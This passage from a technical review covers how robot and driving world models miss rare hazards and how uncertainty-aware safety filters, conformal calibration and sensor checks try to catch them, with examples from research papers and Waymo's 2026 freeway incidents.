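Adding ordinary failures helped much less than adding altered demonstrations. After training on 140 fresh failures of the robot's own policy, the average scores for successful and failing actions differed by only 0.014, compared with 0.124 after training on 140 altered demonstrations. Each altered demonstration begins the same way as a successful one, which may help the model learn which action caused the failure. But the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared beginning may not be the only reason.

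In tests with a real robot arm moving a cup, the researchers compared the model's final predicted images with recordings of success and failure. The predictions for failing actions looked more like success than failure in 27 of 30 tests without the repair and in 10 of 30 with it. Repairing the model on the cup task did not clearly help when the robot had to pick up a cube.

Better predictions did not make the robots more successful. Across the four LIBERO sets, the average success rate was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% with further training on the original data. In a simulated kitchen, one version of the repair lowered success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Using a repaired model to choose the best of several plans had no statistically established benefit.

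### Driving models that leave out the crash

Driving data have a similar gap. Drivers usually resolve dangerous situations before they crash, so even recordings of close calls tend to end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes how this affects models trained on such data.

The Wisconsin researchers tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings that all end in a crash. Each model received one image and the path that the camera car went on to take, but had to predict the movements of other road users as it generated a video of what would follow. With only half a second left before the crash, Vista's video contained a collision in 9% of cases and GEM's in 12%.

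Several kinds of error kept the crash from happening in the videos. In nearly two thirds of the scenes, the camera car left its specified path, for example by stopping, or the gap to the other vehicle never closed. In one scene, Vista made a crossing van vanish. A planner that relies on such videos has little reason to brake rather than drive on.

To repair this, the researchers trained a "neutral" world model on a roughly even mix of routine driving and dashcam footage, including 6,194 clips of crashes. They also gave extra weight to errors in the parts of the image that contain other road users:

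weight = 1 + q · A

Here A is larger where a road user appears, and q is 1 if the model receives the road users' positions in that frame and 0 otherwise. Without the extra weight, the background would dominate training because it fills most of the image.

The table compares the neutral model with Vista.

| Test | Vista | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a collision 0.5 s before a real one | 9% | 86% |
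| Predicts a collision in safe dashcam clips | 2% | 8% |
| Driving score when choosing between two paths | 0.637 | 0.783 |
| Chooses correctly before a dummy starts to cross | 100% | 90% |
| Chooses correctly while the dummy is crossing | 30% | 100% |

The driving score is based on 200 difficult scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark in which two driving policies proposed different paths and only one succeeded. The world model predicted the outcome of each path, and a fixed rule scored the predictions for safety, progress and comfort. Choosing the better path every time would have scored 0.959.

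The last two rows come from a real van approaching a pedestrian dummy on a cart. A person drove the van slowly, and the researchers checked afterwards whether each model would have driven on or braked. The neutral model made three errors in 60 decisions, all of them decisions to brake just before the dummy started to cross.

The neutral model trained on other videos from the dashcam collection used in the crash test, so familiarity with the footage may explain part of its lead on that test. The van test used a new camera in a new place and is better evidence of transfer, but it had only six trials.

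Because crashes are rare, a false-alarm rate of 8% would also produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If one situation in 1,000 is about to end in a crash, a car that braked at every predicted collision would brake needlessly about 80 times for each real danger. The false-alarm rate on ordinary driving footage was at most 1%, which would reduce this to about 10 at most. A planner that compares several paths may brake needlessly even less often, since a falsely predicted collision matters only if it changes which path scores best.

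### Hazards that register but do not change the plan

A driving system can also contain accurate information about a hazard and still drive into it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the driving model Alpamayo-1.5. The model takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

In one experiment, the model drove through 24 simulated reconstructions of real scenes, with and without a stationary vehicle inserted 40 metres ahead in its lane. With the vehicle present, the share of runs with a front collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.3 to 75.0). Gentle braking would have been enough, since stopping in time when the obstacle was 8 to 24 metres ahead required a deceleration of at most 1.4 m/s²,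 far less than the 5 m/s² in the earlier braking example.

An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so Cercola and colleagues also used vehicles that were already in the scenes. In one version the vehicle ahead drove on, and in the other it stopped. In 24 scenes, the car could avoid the stopped vehicle only by braking. The model slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of those scenes. It hit none of the vehicles that drove on.

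Such a crash has three possible explanations. The model may contain no information about the obstacle, it may be unable to generate a braking path, or the information may influence the path too little. The researchers tested each one.

A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the images detected obstacles almost perfectly (0.998, where 1 is perfect). Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, planned paths ran into it. The classifier's result shows that the representation contained information about the obstacle, but it doesn't show that the model used that information.

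The planned distance depended mainly on the car's current speed. In 273 real scenes, it had a correlation of 0.65 with that speed and 0.01 with the distance to the obstacle. In a separate set of clips, removing the record of recent motion changed the forward part of the path roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

The written reasoning had little influence on the plan either. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of written explanations that called for a stop from 10% to 99%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres.

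To find out whether the model could brake at all, they changed how it generates a path without retraining it. Alpamayo-1.5 starts from random noise and turns it into a path x in small steps. The researchers added a correction to each step:

x_next = x + Δt · v(x) − η · ∇E(x)

The term v(x) is the model's own adjustment and Δt is the step size. E(x) is a penalty that grows as the path extends past a safe stopping point. Subtracting its gradient, ∇E(x), pushes the path back, and η sets the strength of the push. The safe stopping point leaves room for half the obstacle's length, the part of the car forward of its reference point, and a margin. If the obstacle's centre is 20 metres ahead and these lengths are 2, 4 and 2 metres, the safe distance is 12 metres.

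When the correction used the obstacle's exact position, it eliminated all 13 collisions in 24 scenes. In a different simulator, at sites that were new to the classifier, 65.0% of planned paths ran into an obstacle without the correction. This fell to 6.0% with the exact position and 11.7% with a position estimated from the model's own image representation. The model could therefore generate a safe path, and its image representation already contained much of the information needed to do so.

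The repair does not yet work automatically everywhere. The estimator failed when the researchers moved it unchanged from one simulator to the other. Even after retraining, it could not reliably distinguish a stopped vehicle from one moving ahead in traffic, which could cause braking at the wrong time.

A stopped vehicle is a familiar object, but recordings seldom show a car still approaching one at speed, because human drivers normally avoid that situation. Ordinary tests can therefore miss the fault. In the 273 real scenes, most objects were cars parked at the kerb, and only 2.5% of the planned paths overlapped one. All the hazards that exposed the fault were simulated, so the collision rates do not estimate how often the model would crash on a real road.

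### Obstacles that appear only at test time

An agent that can avoid touching an unfamiliar object does not need to know what the object does. *DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) applied this idea to robot arms. Its policy was trained only on movements through empty space and first encountered obstacles in the tests.

They began with recordings of an arm moving objects and kept the parts where it grasps or releases something. Between those parts, they replaced the arm's path with random arcs. Each arc has a label with two numbers,

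(φ cos θ, φ sin θ)

where φ sets how strongly the path bends and θ sets the direction. The policy learned to follow the arc that its label describes. In the simulated tests, it worked as follows:

1. Draw 32 sets of labels at random.
2. Generate a path for each set.
3. Calculate how far the arm would penetrate the obstacle on each path.
4. Start along the path with the least penetration, then repeat with new labels after ten steps.

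O'Mahoney and colleagues compared DetAug with three other methods. DemoGen trains with artificial obstacles and is given the real obstacle's shape at test time. CAPE and AEGIS leave the trained policy unchanged and correct its movements during use. The table breaks down the simulated trials by outcome, using figures calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Finished without a collision | No collision, but did not finish | Collided |
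|---|---|---|---|
| DetAug | 52.2% | 13.2% | 34.6% |
| CAPE | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% |
| AEGIS | 26.6% | 37.6% | 35.8% |
| DemoGen | 20.3% | 6.0% | 73.7% |

DetAug completed the most tasks without a collision, but CAPE had fewer collisions. CAPE often avoided the obstacle but then ran out of time because it could not find a way around it. Which method is better depends on how harmful a collision would be compared with an unfinished task. In these tests, a collision did not end the trial, and some arms that collided still finished the task.

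The conditions were also favourable, since the policy received the simulator's exact state instead of camera images and the collision check used the obstacle's known shape. The evaluation excluded about 20% of the tasks because no recorded grasp would have avoided the obstacle, and every method scored close to zero on them. Counting those tasks as failures would lower DetAug's 52.2% to about 42%.

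On a real robot arm, with cups, a tube, a jar and a rack as obstacles, DetAug succeeded in 35 of 40 trials and DemoGen was close behind with 32. CAPE and AEGIS, which correct a fixed policy, succeeded in only 14 and 12.

A rule against touching solid objects covers many new hazards without data on their effects. It does not cover a wet floor or a patch of ice, which an agent may not recognise as an obstacle. It can also make an agent avoid harmless things, such as a curtain it could push aside.

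### Learning after first contact

An agent can detect some hazards only by touching them. *TAMPC* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a controller for a robot that has no vision and has never encountered a wall. The robot senses only positions and the force of contact. The controller learns its world model from random movements in open space, so at first it predicts that the robot will pass through any wall.

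The controller deals with a wall in four stages:

1. It compares each movement with the prediction. If the error is much larger than in training, it infers that something new is affecting the robot.
2. It learns a local correction from up to 50 recent movements, which may let the robot slide along the wall.
3. If the robot's progress drops below 60% of its speed in open space, the controller treats the place as a trap and tries to get the robot moving again in any direction.
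4. It remembers the position and action that led into the trap, and penalises similar choices later.

The penalty adds up a term for every remembered trap:

penalty = Σ s(u, u′) / d(x, x′)²

Here x and u are the position and action being considered, and x′ and u′ are the remembered ones. The distance between the positions is d, and s is 1 when the actions are the same and 0 when they are very different. The robot can therefore return to a spot beside the trap if it tries a different action there, which helps when the goal is right next to a wall.

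Zhong and colleagues gave the robot ten attempts at each of eight tasks, six of them simulated. It had to push a block around walls or find a hole behind them for a peg. The controller succeeded in 62 of 80 attempts. Two older methods for escaping traps succeeded in 45 and 48, and did better on some of the easier peg tasks. A planner that never updated its model failed every time, as did one that updated it but did not look for traps. Recognising that the prediction was wrong was not enough, because the robot often had to move away from the goal before it could get around the wall.

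The walls in these tasks block the robot without damaging it, so it can learn from as many contacts as it needs. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) considers hazards that end the attempt. The agent stores each catastrophic state-action pair in a table, and a shield prevents it from taking that action in that state again.

The method was tested in a gridworld where lava covers random tiles. Stepping into lava ends the episode and subtracts 1,000 points, while reaching the goal adds 10. The agent receives only a code for the current arrangement of lava and cannot see the lava itself, so what it learns about one arrangement does not help it recognise lava in another. About 94% of episodes contain no lava, and the rest come from an enormous number of possible arrangements, most of them very rare.

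The agent with the table never repeated a catastrophic action and was the only one to learn the best route reliably. Agents using several methods designed for safe learning ended up barely moving. Ten agents that shared a table learned the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, because when one agent died, the others could avoid the action that killed it.

A hazard must still cause a catastrophe before it can be added to the table. Suppose a fleet can meet 1,000 kinds of deadly hazard, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing on any trip. Without a table, about 1% of trips would end in death, or about 1,000 deaths in 100,000 trips. A perfect shared table would reduce this to about 632, because it could not prevent the first death from each hazard. After those 100,000 trips, about 0.37% of new trips would still end in death from hazards not yet in the table.

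The table also needs to record the action that caused the harm. When an agent jumps into lava, that action is the jump, even though the harm occurs when it lands. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent is told which action was the mistake, but in practice identifying it might require an accident investigation. A table that matches only exact states is also useless for a robot that moves continuously, since the robot almost never returns to the same state. A learned classifier could recognise similar states, but it could also miss one and let the agent repeat a mistake.

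An agent cannot learn to avoid a hazard by encountering it if the first encounter is fatal. It needs protection beforehand, which could come from recordings of people's accidents, failures in a simulator, a general rule about obstacles, or treating its own uncertainty as a warning.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Driverless taxis meet unusual situations on public roads, where no one can restart the episode. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes documents from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, that list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026. Three more followed on November 9. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or injury.

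*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two events in the San Francisco Bay Area that led to official action. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

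On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company has now halted freeway rides in California twice in 2026.

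Waymo then issued two recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had already corrected with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix for this problem and was keeping its cars off freeways. An earlier Waymo recall, described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, followed incidents in which cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps.

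A car could enter a closed lane because it did not detect the closure, misinterpreted it, or detected it but did not change course. The incidents alone are not enough to determine which of these happened, or whether similar closures were missing from the training data.

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than that of human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. An independent study, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

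Waymo published the 82% figure in September, before the freeway incidents of October and November. The figure counts only crashes that injure someone, so an updated version would still leave out all 11 closed-lane incidents and any later ones like them, although the state considered the danger serious enough to stop the service.

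## Detecting that the model may be wrong and acting cautiously

An agent that has never encountered acid cannot predict what acid does, but it may be able to tell that its prediction is unreliable. It could then avoid the acid without knowing why it is dangerous. To do this, the agent needs a measure of its own uncertainty and a threshold above which it acts cautiously, and it has to react while it can still turn back.

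### Disagreement as a warning

A safety filter that relies on a world model inherits the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car heading into an obstacle that no car entered in the training data. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe place, much as the driving models in the previous section left out the crash. A filter that relies on this prediction therefore does not intervene.

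Their filter, UNISafe, treats such unreliable predictions as failures in their own right:

1. Train a world model on recordings, with a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe latent states and negative for known failures.
2. Train five or ten small networks, from different random starting weights, to predict the next latent state. Each gives an average and a spread.
3. Measure how much the networks disagree about each step, and call this u.
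4. Choose a threshold ε for u, using recordings kept out of training.
5. Learn, inside the world model, which states still leave a way to avoid both known failures and steps with u above ε, and learn a fallback policy that takes it.

The measure in step 3 is

u = H(all predictions pooled) − average H(each prediction)

where H is a measure of spread called entropy. Suppose two networks predict a block's position 4 cm apart. If each expects the block to land within about 1 cm of its own prediction (one standard deviation), u is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each expects a spread of 4 cm, u is only 0.12, because a gap of 4 cm is then unremarkable. The measure therefore responds to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data, and mostly ignores ordinary randomness.

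For step 5, UNISafe adds u to the latent state and gives each state a safety margin:

m(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }

Here κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the prediction that led to it is too uncertain. The safety value V then looks ahead:

V(now) = min{ m(now), best V(next) over all actions }

A negative V means that even the best actions lead to failure or an unfamiliar situation. UNISafe can therefore turn the robot back early, just as a predictive shield brakes before the robot hits a wall. (In training, the formula also includes a discount factor.)

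At run time, the filter allows a proposed action if the predicted next state has a high enough V, and otherwise switches to the fallback policy. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that halts and requests human help if the fallback action is also too uncertain.

### Calibrating the threshold

If ε is too low, the robot stops for everything, and if it is too high, the filter misses real dangers. Conformal prediction is a way to choose such a threshold from data. The developer scores n cases kept out of training, sorts the scores and picks an error target α. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

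k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 scores and a 5% target, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new case adds a 100th score, which is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. With fewer than 19 scores, no finite threshold can guarantee a 5% error rate.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. With 99 scores per set, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

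Successive steps in a recording resemble each other, so Seo and colleagues calculate one score per recording instead of one per step. For their real robot, they had 30 recordings and a 10% target, so the threshold is the 28th smallest score.

The method assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them all would not change their joint probability. Another run of the same task in the same conditions roughly meets this assumption, but a novel hazard does not. If none of the 99 calibration cases contains acid, the score for acid is not equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks. It might always rank highest, or it might never cross the threshold.

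UNISafe's calibration therefore limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not limit missed hazards. A developer can limit misses by calibrating on dangerous cases instead, but that limit covers only dangers like those in the calibration set.

### What UNISafe prevented

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a world model that received images of the scene. None of the 1,000 training runs entered the unsafe areas, so the filter had no examples of failure. It still kept the car safe in 97% of test runs. When they raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3, the filter classified more than half of the unsafe states as safe.

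This test favoured the method because everything unfamiliar was also unsafe. In another test, the car could safely drive off the edge of the map, where it had little data. To stop the filter from treating that area as dangerous, Seo and colleagues switched off the uncertainty penalty there, using the simulator's record of the car's true position, which a real car would not have.

Uncertainty mattered most when failures were rare in the training data. Seo and colleagues added runs of random driving to 1,000 expert runs. The table shows how this affected each filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states.

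| Random runs added | Known failures only | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

In the next task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Dropping the top block counted as a failure. In the harder version, the blocks' size, weight and friction varied.

| Version | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
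| Standard | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| | UNISafe, simpler measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Harder | None | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| | Known failures only | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| | UNISafe | 64% | 22% | 14% |

The simpler measure, which does not separate missing data from ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished. Even the standard UNISafe overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the filter that used only known failures.

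On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had each made the tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures, compared with 8% with UNISafe. The replays do not show how often the robot would have gone on to extract a block, and the blocks always started in the same arrangement.

UNISafe also coped with a change of colour in the target block. When the scene looked very different from training, it halted.

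### Keeping plans close to the training data

The planner in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, mentioned earlier, treats unfamiliarity as a cost. It measures this with a novelty detector, a network that compresses each predicted latent state and then reconstructs it. The detector trains on the same images as the world model, so it reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score for a plan, where lower is better, is

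J = distance to the goal + w · (sum of the reconstruction errors)

In the simulated tests, a robot arm moved particles, rope or cloth, with no hazards. The table shows how much each weight changed the final distance between the material and its target arrangement, compared with using no detector. A minus sign means the material ended up closer to the target.

| Weight w | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
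|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

The detector helped with rope and cloth at every weight tested. The benefit for particles was small and depended on the weight. Each figure comes from only five scenes.

This planner differs from UNISafe in two ways that matter for safety. Its penalty sets no limit on unfamiliarity, so enough progress towards the goal can outweigh any amount of it. It also examines only the predicted states. If a world model wrongly predicts that a car will move out of an obstacle to a safe place, the predicted state looks familiar and the planner can miss the error. Seo and colleagues found the same weakness in another kind of detector, whose balanced accuracy in the car test was 78% when it examined latent states alone and 93% when it also took the action into account.

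Both methods also avoid unfamiliar situations that are harmless, so they could rule out most of the useful routes for a robot that has to explore a new building.

### When all the networks make the same mistake

Networks that learn from the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Dreamer-type world models. Disagreement between the networks reflected uncertainty about a single step but did not reliably reflect the error that builds up over a long prediction. The predictions tended to drift back towards familiar latent states, where the networks agreed again even as the error grew.

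In *When World Models Lie*, a simulated car trained on ordinary ground entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's measure of disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

The paper's own filter, from September 2026, instead checks each prediction against what happens next:

1. Measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the new observation.
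2. Use the record of these errors to set a radius q.
3. Search all latent states within q of the next predicted state for the one with the lowest safety value.
4. Switch to the fallback policy if that value is too low.

The radius is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors, and αₜ changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ · (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01. Four steps without a miss cancel out one miss, so the miss rate should settle near 20%. A cap on the radius, calibrated on earlier recordings, keeps the search from moving too far into latent states that correspond to nothing real.

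The paper proves a limit on misses, but it is loose. With the settings of its robot-arm simulation, at least 95% of runs that resemble the calibration runs will have a miss rate of at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

where T is the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, that is 47%. The limit also covers errors in prediction, not collisions.

In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to carry a globe past a vase, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures under ordinary conditions. When the researchers delayed the images or changed the time between steps, UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often stalled because its disagreement kept crossing the threshold. In the earlier tomato test, which replayed recorded actions, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many runs as the best competing filter when the images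 were out of date.

ACoFi, an earlier adaptive filter, instead checks whether the learned safety values are consistent with each other. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) showed that ACoFi led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. In the slippery zone, however, the safety values all came from the same wrong world model, so they stayed consistent and ACoFi did not react in time.

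Checking predictions against observations detects an error only after it has happened. This was soon enough for the car, which could learn that the ground was slippery before it reached the obstacle, but an agent that steps into acid learns of its error only as it dies. Disagreement between the networks can give an earlier warning, though the networks may not always disagree when they are wrong.

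### Enlarging obstacles by a measured margin

Calibration can also correct the sensors' output before it reaches the planner. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, introduced a way to do this for robots that navigate indoors. Their robot uses an existing detector that draws a box around each obstacle. The calibration works as follows:

1. Run the detector from many viewpoints in each of a set of rooms where the true positions of the obstacles are known.
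2. For each room, find the smallest margin that makes the enlarged boxes cover every obstacle from every viewpoint.
3. Sort the margins and choose a threshold by conformal prediction.
4. In a new room, enlarge every box by that margin.

The correction must use the worst viewpoint in each room because larger boxes change the robot's route, and on the new route the robot views obstacles from angles where the detector may do worse. For a safety target of 85%, the worst-viewpoint method gave a margin of 73 cm, while averaging over viewpoints gave 2 cm.

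A margin of 73 cm on every side could easily block a room. To avoid this, the robot treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far places it inside an enlarged box. If the boxes from each view cover the real obstacles, the area where they overlap across views does too.

In 100 new simulated rooms with chairs, the robot never collided, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with the other methods. A real four-legged robot then used the margin from the simulation in 30 arrangements of chairs. It stayed safe in 90% of them, while the averaging method led to collisions in half.

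The guarantee assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms and that nothing moves. The chairs in the tests were not used in calibration, but they were the same kind of object as those that were. If the perception system produced no box for a glass table, the table would remain uncovered unless a nearby box happened to reach it. Even when the assumptions hold, the target allows a collision in up to 15% of rooms.

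### What the latent state leaves out

If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same latent state, a filter that relies only on latent states must make the same decision in both. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which the world model predicts every latent state perfectly and always indicates safety, while the real system becomes more and more dangerous. Neither disagreement nor prediction error could reveal the problem, because the latent predictions are all correct.

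They also show that if the missing part of the state settles by itself, a filter can still protect the real system by keeping two extra margins, one for prediction errors and one for differences in safety that the latent state does not capture.

Sometimes the sensors don't record the dangerous property. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax on a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, which shows temperature, the filter lifted the pan every time.

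Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this problem. A classifier using colour images judged correctly whether the wax was overheated in 87% of cases, against 97% with infrared images. But most cases were safe, so a classifier could score well by usually predicting safety. Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, and the infrared images about 80%.

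They then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared ones as well. Its filter learned to respond to overheating and lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the colour images still contained no more information about temperature, so the filter still could not time the lift accurately. It lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than with the infrared camera.

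In another task, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened but not whether the bottle was full. In over half of the cases where the robot's next movements caused a spill, the uncalibrated camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. Kim and colleagues then calibrated the filter on 50 spills, aiming to let through about 12% of future ones.

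| Sensors | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: safe pour refused |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch sensor | 14% | 40% |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe with a full bottle. But the camera-only filter still could not detect which bottles were full, so it met its target by refusing almost everything.

### The cost in refused actions

The encoder can also discard a hazard that the sensors recorded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. The maze contained a randomly placed block that was visible in the camera images. When the safety filter rejected an action, the ball braked. Any contact with the block or a wall counted as a failure.

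They compared filters that used latent states from three sources: the planner's own encoder, a version of that encoder also trained to predict safety, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. Another filter used the simulator's true state. They reported goals reached as a share of the episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and contacts as a share of all episodes.

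| Filter works from | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached | Ended in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's encoder | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| Planner's encoder with safety training | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |
| True state | 26% | – | 74% | 3% |

The separate encoder's filter refused about half as many safe actions as the other two latent filters and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. It also allowed slightly more contacts, mostly with walls. (In the trials with the planner, this filter used a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.)

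Mootz and colleagues tested whether each encoder retained information about the block. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's encoder treated both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the separate encoder accepted the action in the safe scene and rejected it in the dangerous one in 86% of pairs.

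The 2% target covers all dangers together, and most of them came from the walls, so the target hid this failure. A developer who needs protection from one kind of hazard has to measure misses for that kind separately.

The filter with the true state still refused 26% of safe actions, so missing information is not the only reason for refusals. Its classifier was also imperfect. Stricter targets raise refusals steeply. When the target was tightened from 2% to 0.2%, the filter on the planner's encoder refused 67% of safe actions and the one on the separate encoder refused 28%. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, so the target does not strictly apply to the actions a planner chooses.

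### Ignoring a surprise or heeding it

When an observation contradicts the world model, either the sensor or the model may be wrong. Zollicoffer and colleagues had their agent discard the most surprising sensors. This is right if the sensors are faulty, but it can also discard evidence of a real hazard. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) argues that a surprise is also a signal to learn from, and that the observed system may have changed.

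An agent cannot tell from the size of a surprise whether its sensor is faulty or its surroundings have changed, because a broken camera and a fallen tree can both produce a large one. Its decision should depend on the penalties as well as the probabilities. Suppose one camera shows an unexpected object, and a fault is ten times as likely as a real obstacle. The chance of an obstacle is then 1 in 11, or about 9%. With the earlier penalties of 100 for a catastrophe and 4 for a detour, a detour is worthwhile when that chance is above 4%, so the agent should take the detour even though the camera is probably wrong.

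A second sensor can change that decision. Suppose a lidar detects 90% of such obstacles and reports one by mistake 1% of the time. If it also detects an object, the chance of a real obstacle rises to 90%. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1% and the agent can drive on. These figures hold only if the two sensors fail independently, which they may not do in fog.

Robots can also gather evidence by acting. In *Classifying and Recovering from Sensing Failures in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Murphy and Hershberger had a robot list possible causes of a sensing failure, including a broken sensor, a change in the surroundings and a wrong expectation, and then interact with its environment to test them. The table applies this idea to distinguishing a faulty sensor from a new hazard. The checks in the table are inferred from how the two causes differ, and none of the studies above tested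 them as a set.

| Check | Suggests a faulty sensor | Suggests a new hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different kind of sensor | It registers nothing | It registers something in the same place |
| Move or turn | The object stays in the same part of the image | The object stays in the same place in the world |
| Observe something familiar | The sensor misreports that too | The sensor reports it correctly |
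| Compare errors across places and actions | They occur everywhere | They begin in one area or after one kind of action |

The first check can mislead when a sensor works but is unsuited to the hazard. *Use of Dempster-Shafer Conflict Metric to Detect Interpretation Inconsistency* (2012) notes that laser scanners cannot detect clean glass and that sonar has difficulty with smooth walls. A laser scanner that registers nothing is therefore weak evidence that no glass door is present. The paper evaluates measures of conflict between readings as a way to distinguish such cases from ordinary noise.

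An agent does not always need to find the cause of a problem before responding to it. In *Handling Sensing Failures in Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Murphy and Hershberger, 1999), the robots skipped the diagnosis when every possible cause called for the same response. Slowing down is often such a response, because it helps with both a faulty camera and a fallen tree, and it gives the agent time to look again. It is less suitable on a freeway, where a stopped car is a hazard, so the car may have to work out the cause while moving.
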